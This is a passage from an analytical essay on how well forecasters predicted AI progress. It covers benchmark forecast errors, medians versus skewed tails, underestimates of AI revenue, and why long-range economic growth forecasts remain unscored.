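The choice of questions adds another bias. Cotra notes that milestones that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI progress on most benchmarks and still be right about progress on ordinary work, which is harder to score.

A real error doesn't always mean that a forecast should have had more skew. Suppose a forecast of a benchmark score has a mode of 40% and a mean of 45%. If the whole distribution was 20 points too low, correcting it moves them to 60% and 65%, and the gap is still five points. If only the upper tail was too thin, correcting it raises the mean but leaves the mode at 40%, so the gap widens.

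The superforecasters' errors look more like the result of medians that were too low than of a tail that was too thin. If a thin tail were the only problem, about half of the outcomes should have fallen below their medians, but none of the four did. Four related results are weak evidence, but they give more reason to raise the central forecast than to add skew around it.

### Economic effects

Forecasters who are accurate about AI capabilities aren't necessarily accurate about economics. AI Digest's respondents did fairly well on benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and then grew almost fivefold, so even someone who started from the correct figure and expected it to triple, to $19.2 billion, would have guessed too low. Metaculus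 users erred in the other direction, expecting slightly more growth than occurred in indicators such as the stock market value of technology companies.

Neither result tests a forecast of economic growth. Revenue of $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of American GDP, so it could double again with almost no direct effect on the growth rate. Whether AI speeds up growth depends on how much more its customers produce, which is what the economists in the 2026 survey disagreed about. Their growth forecasts for 2025–29 can't be scored until after 2029, and those for 2045–49 can't be scored until after 2049.

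Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. So far, accuracy on short-range questions, such as those about benchmarks, hasn't helped identify whose long-range probabilities to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI.

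Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. In the summer of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That forecast skews upward if its 10th percentile is above zero. Nobody will be able to check the skew if progress is slow or moderate, and if progress is rapid, there will be only one outcome to compare it with.
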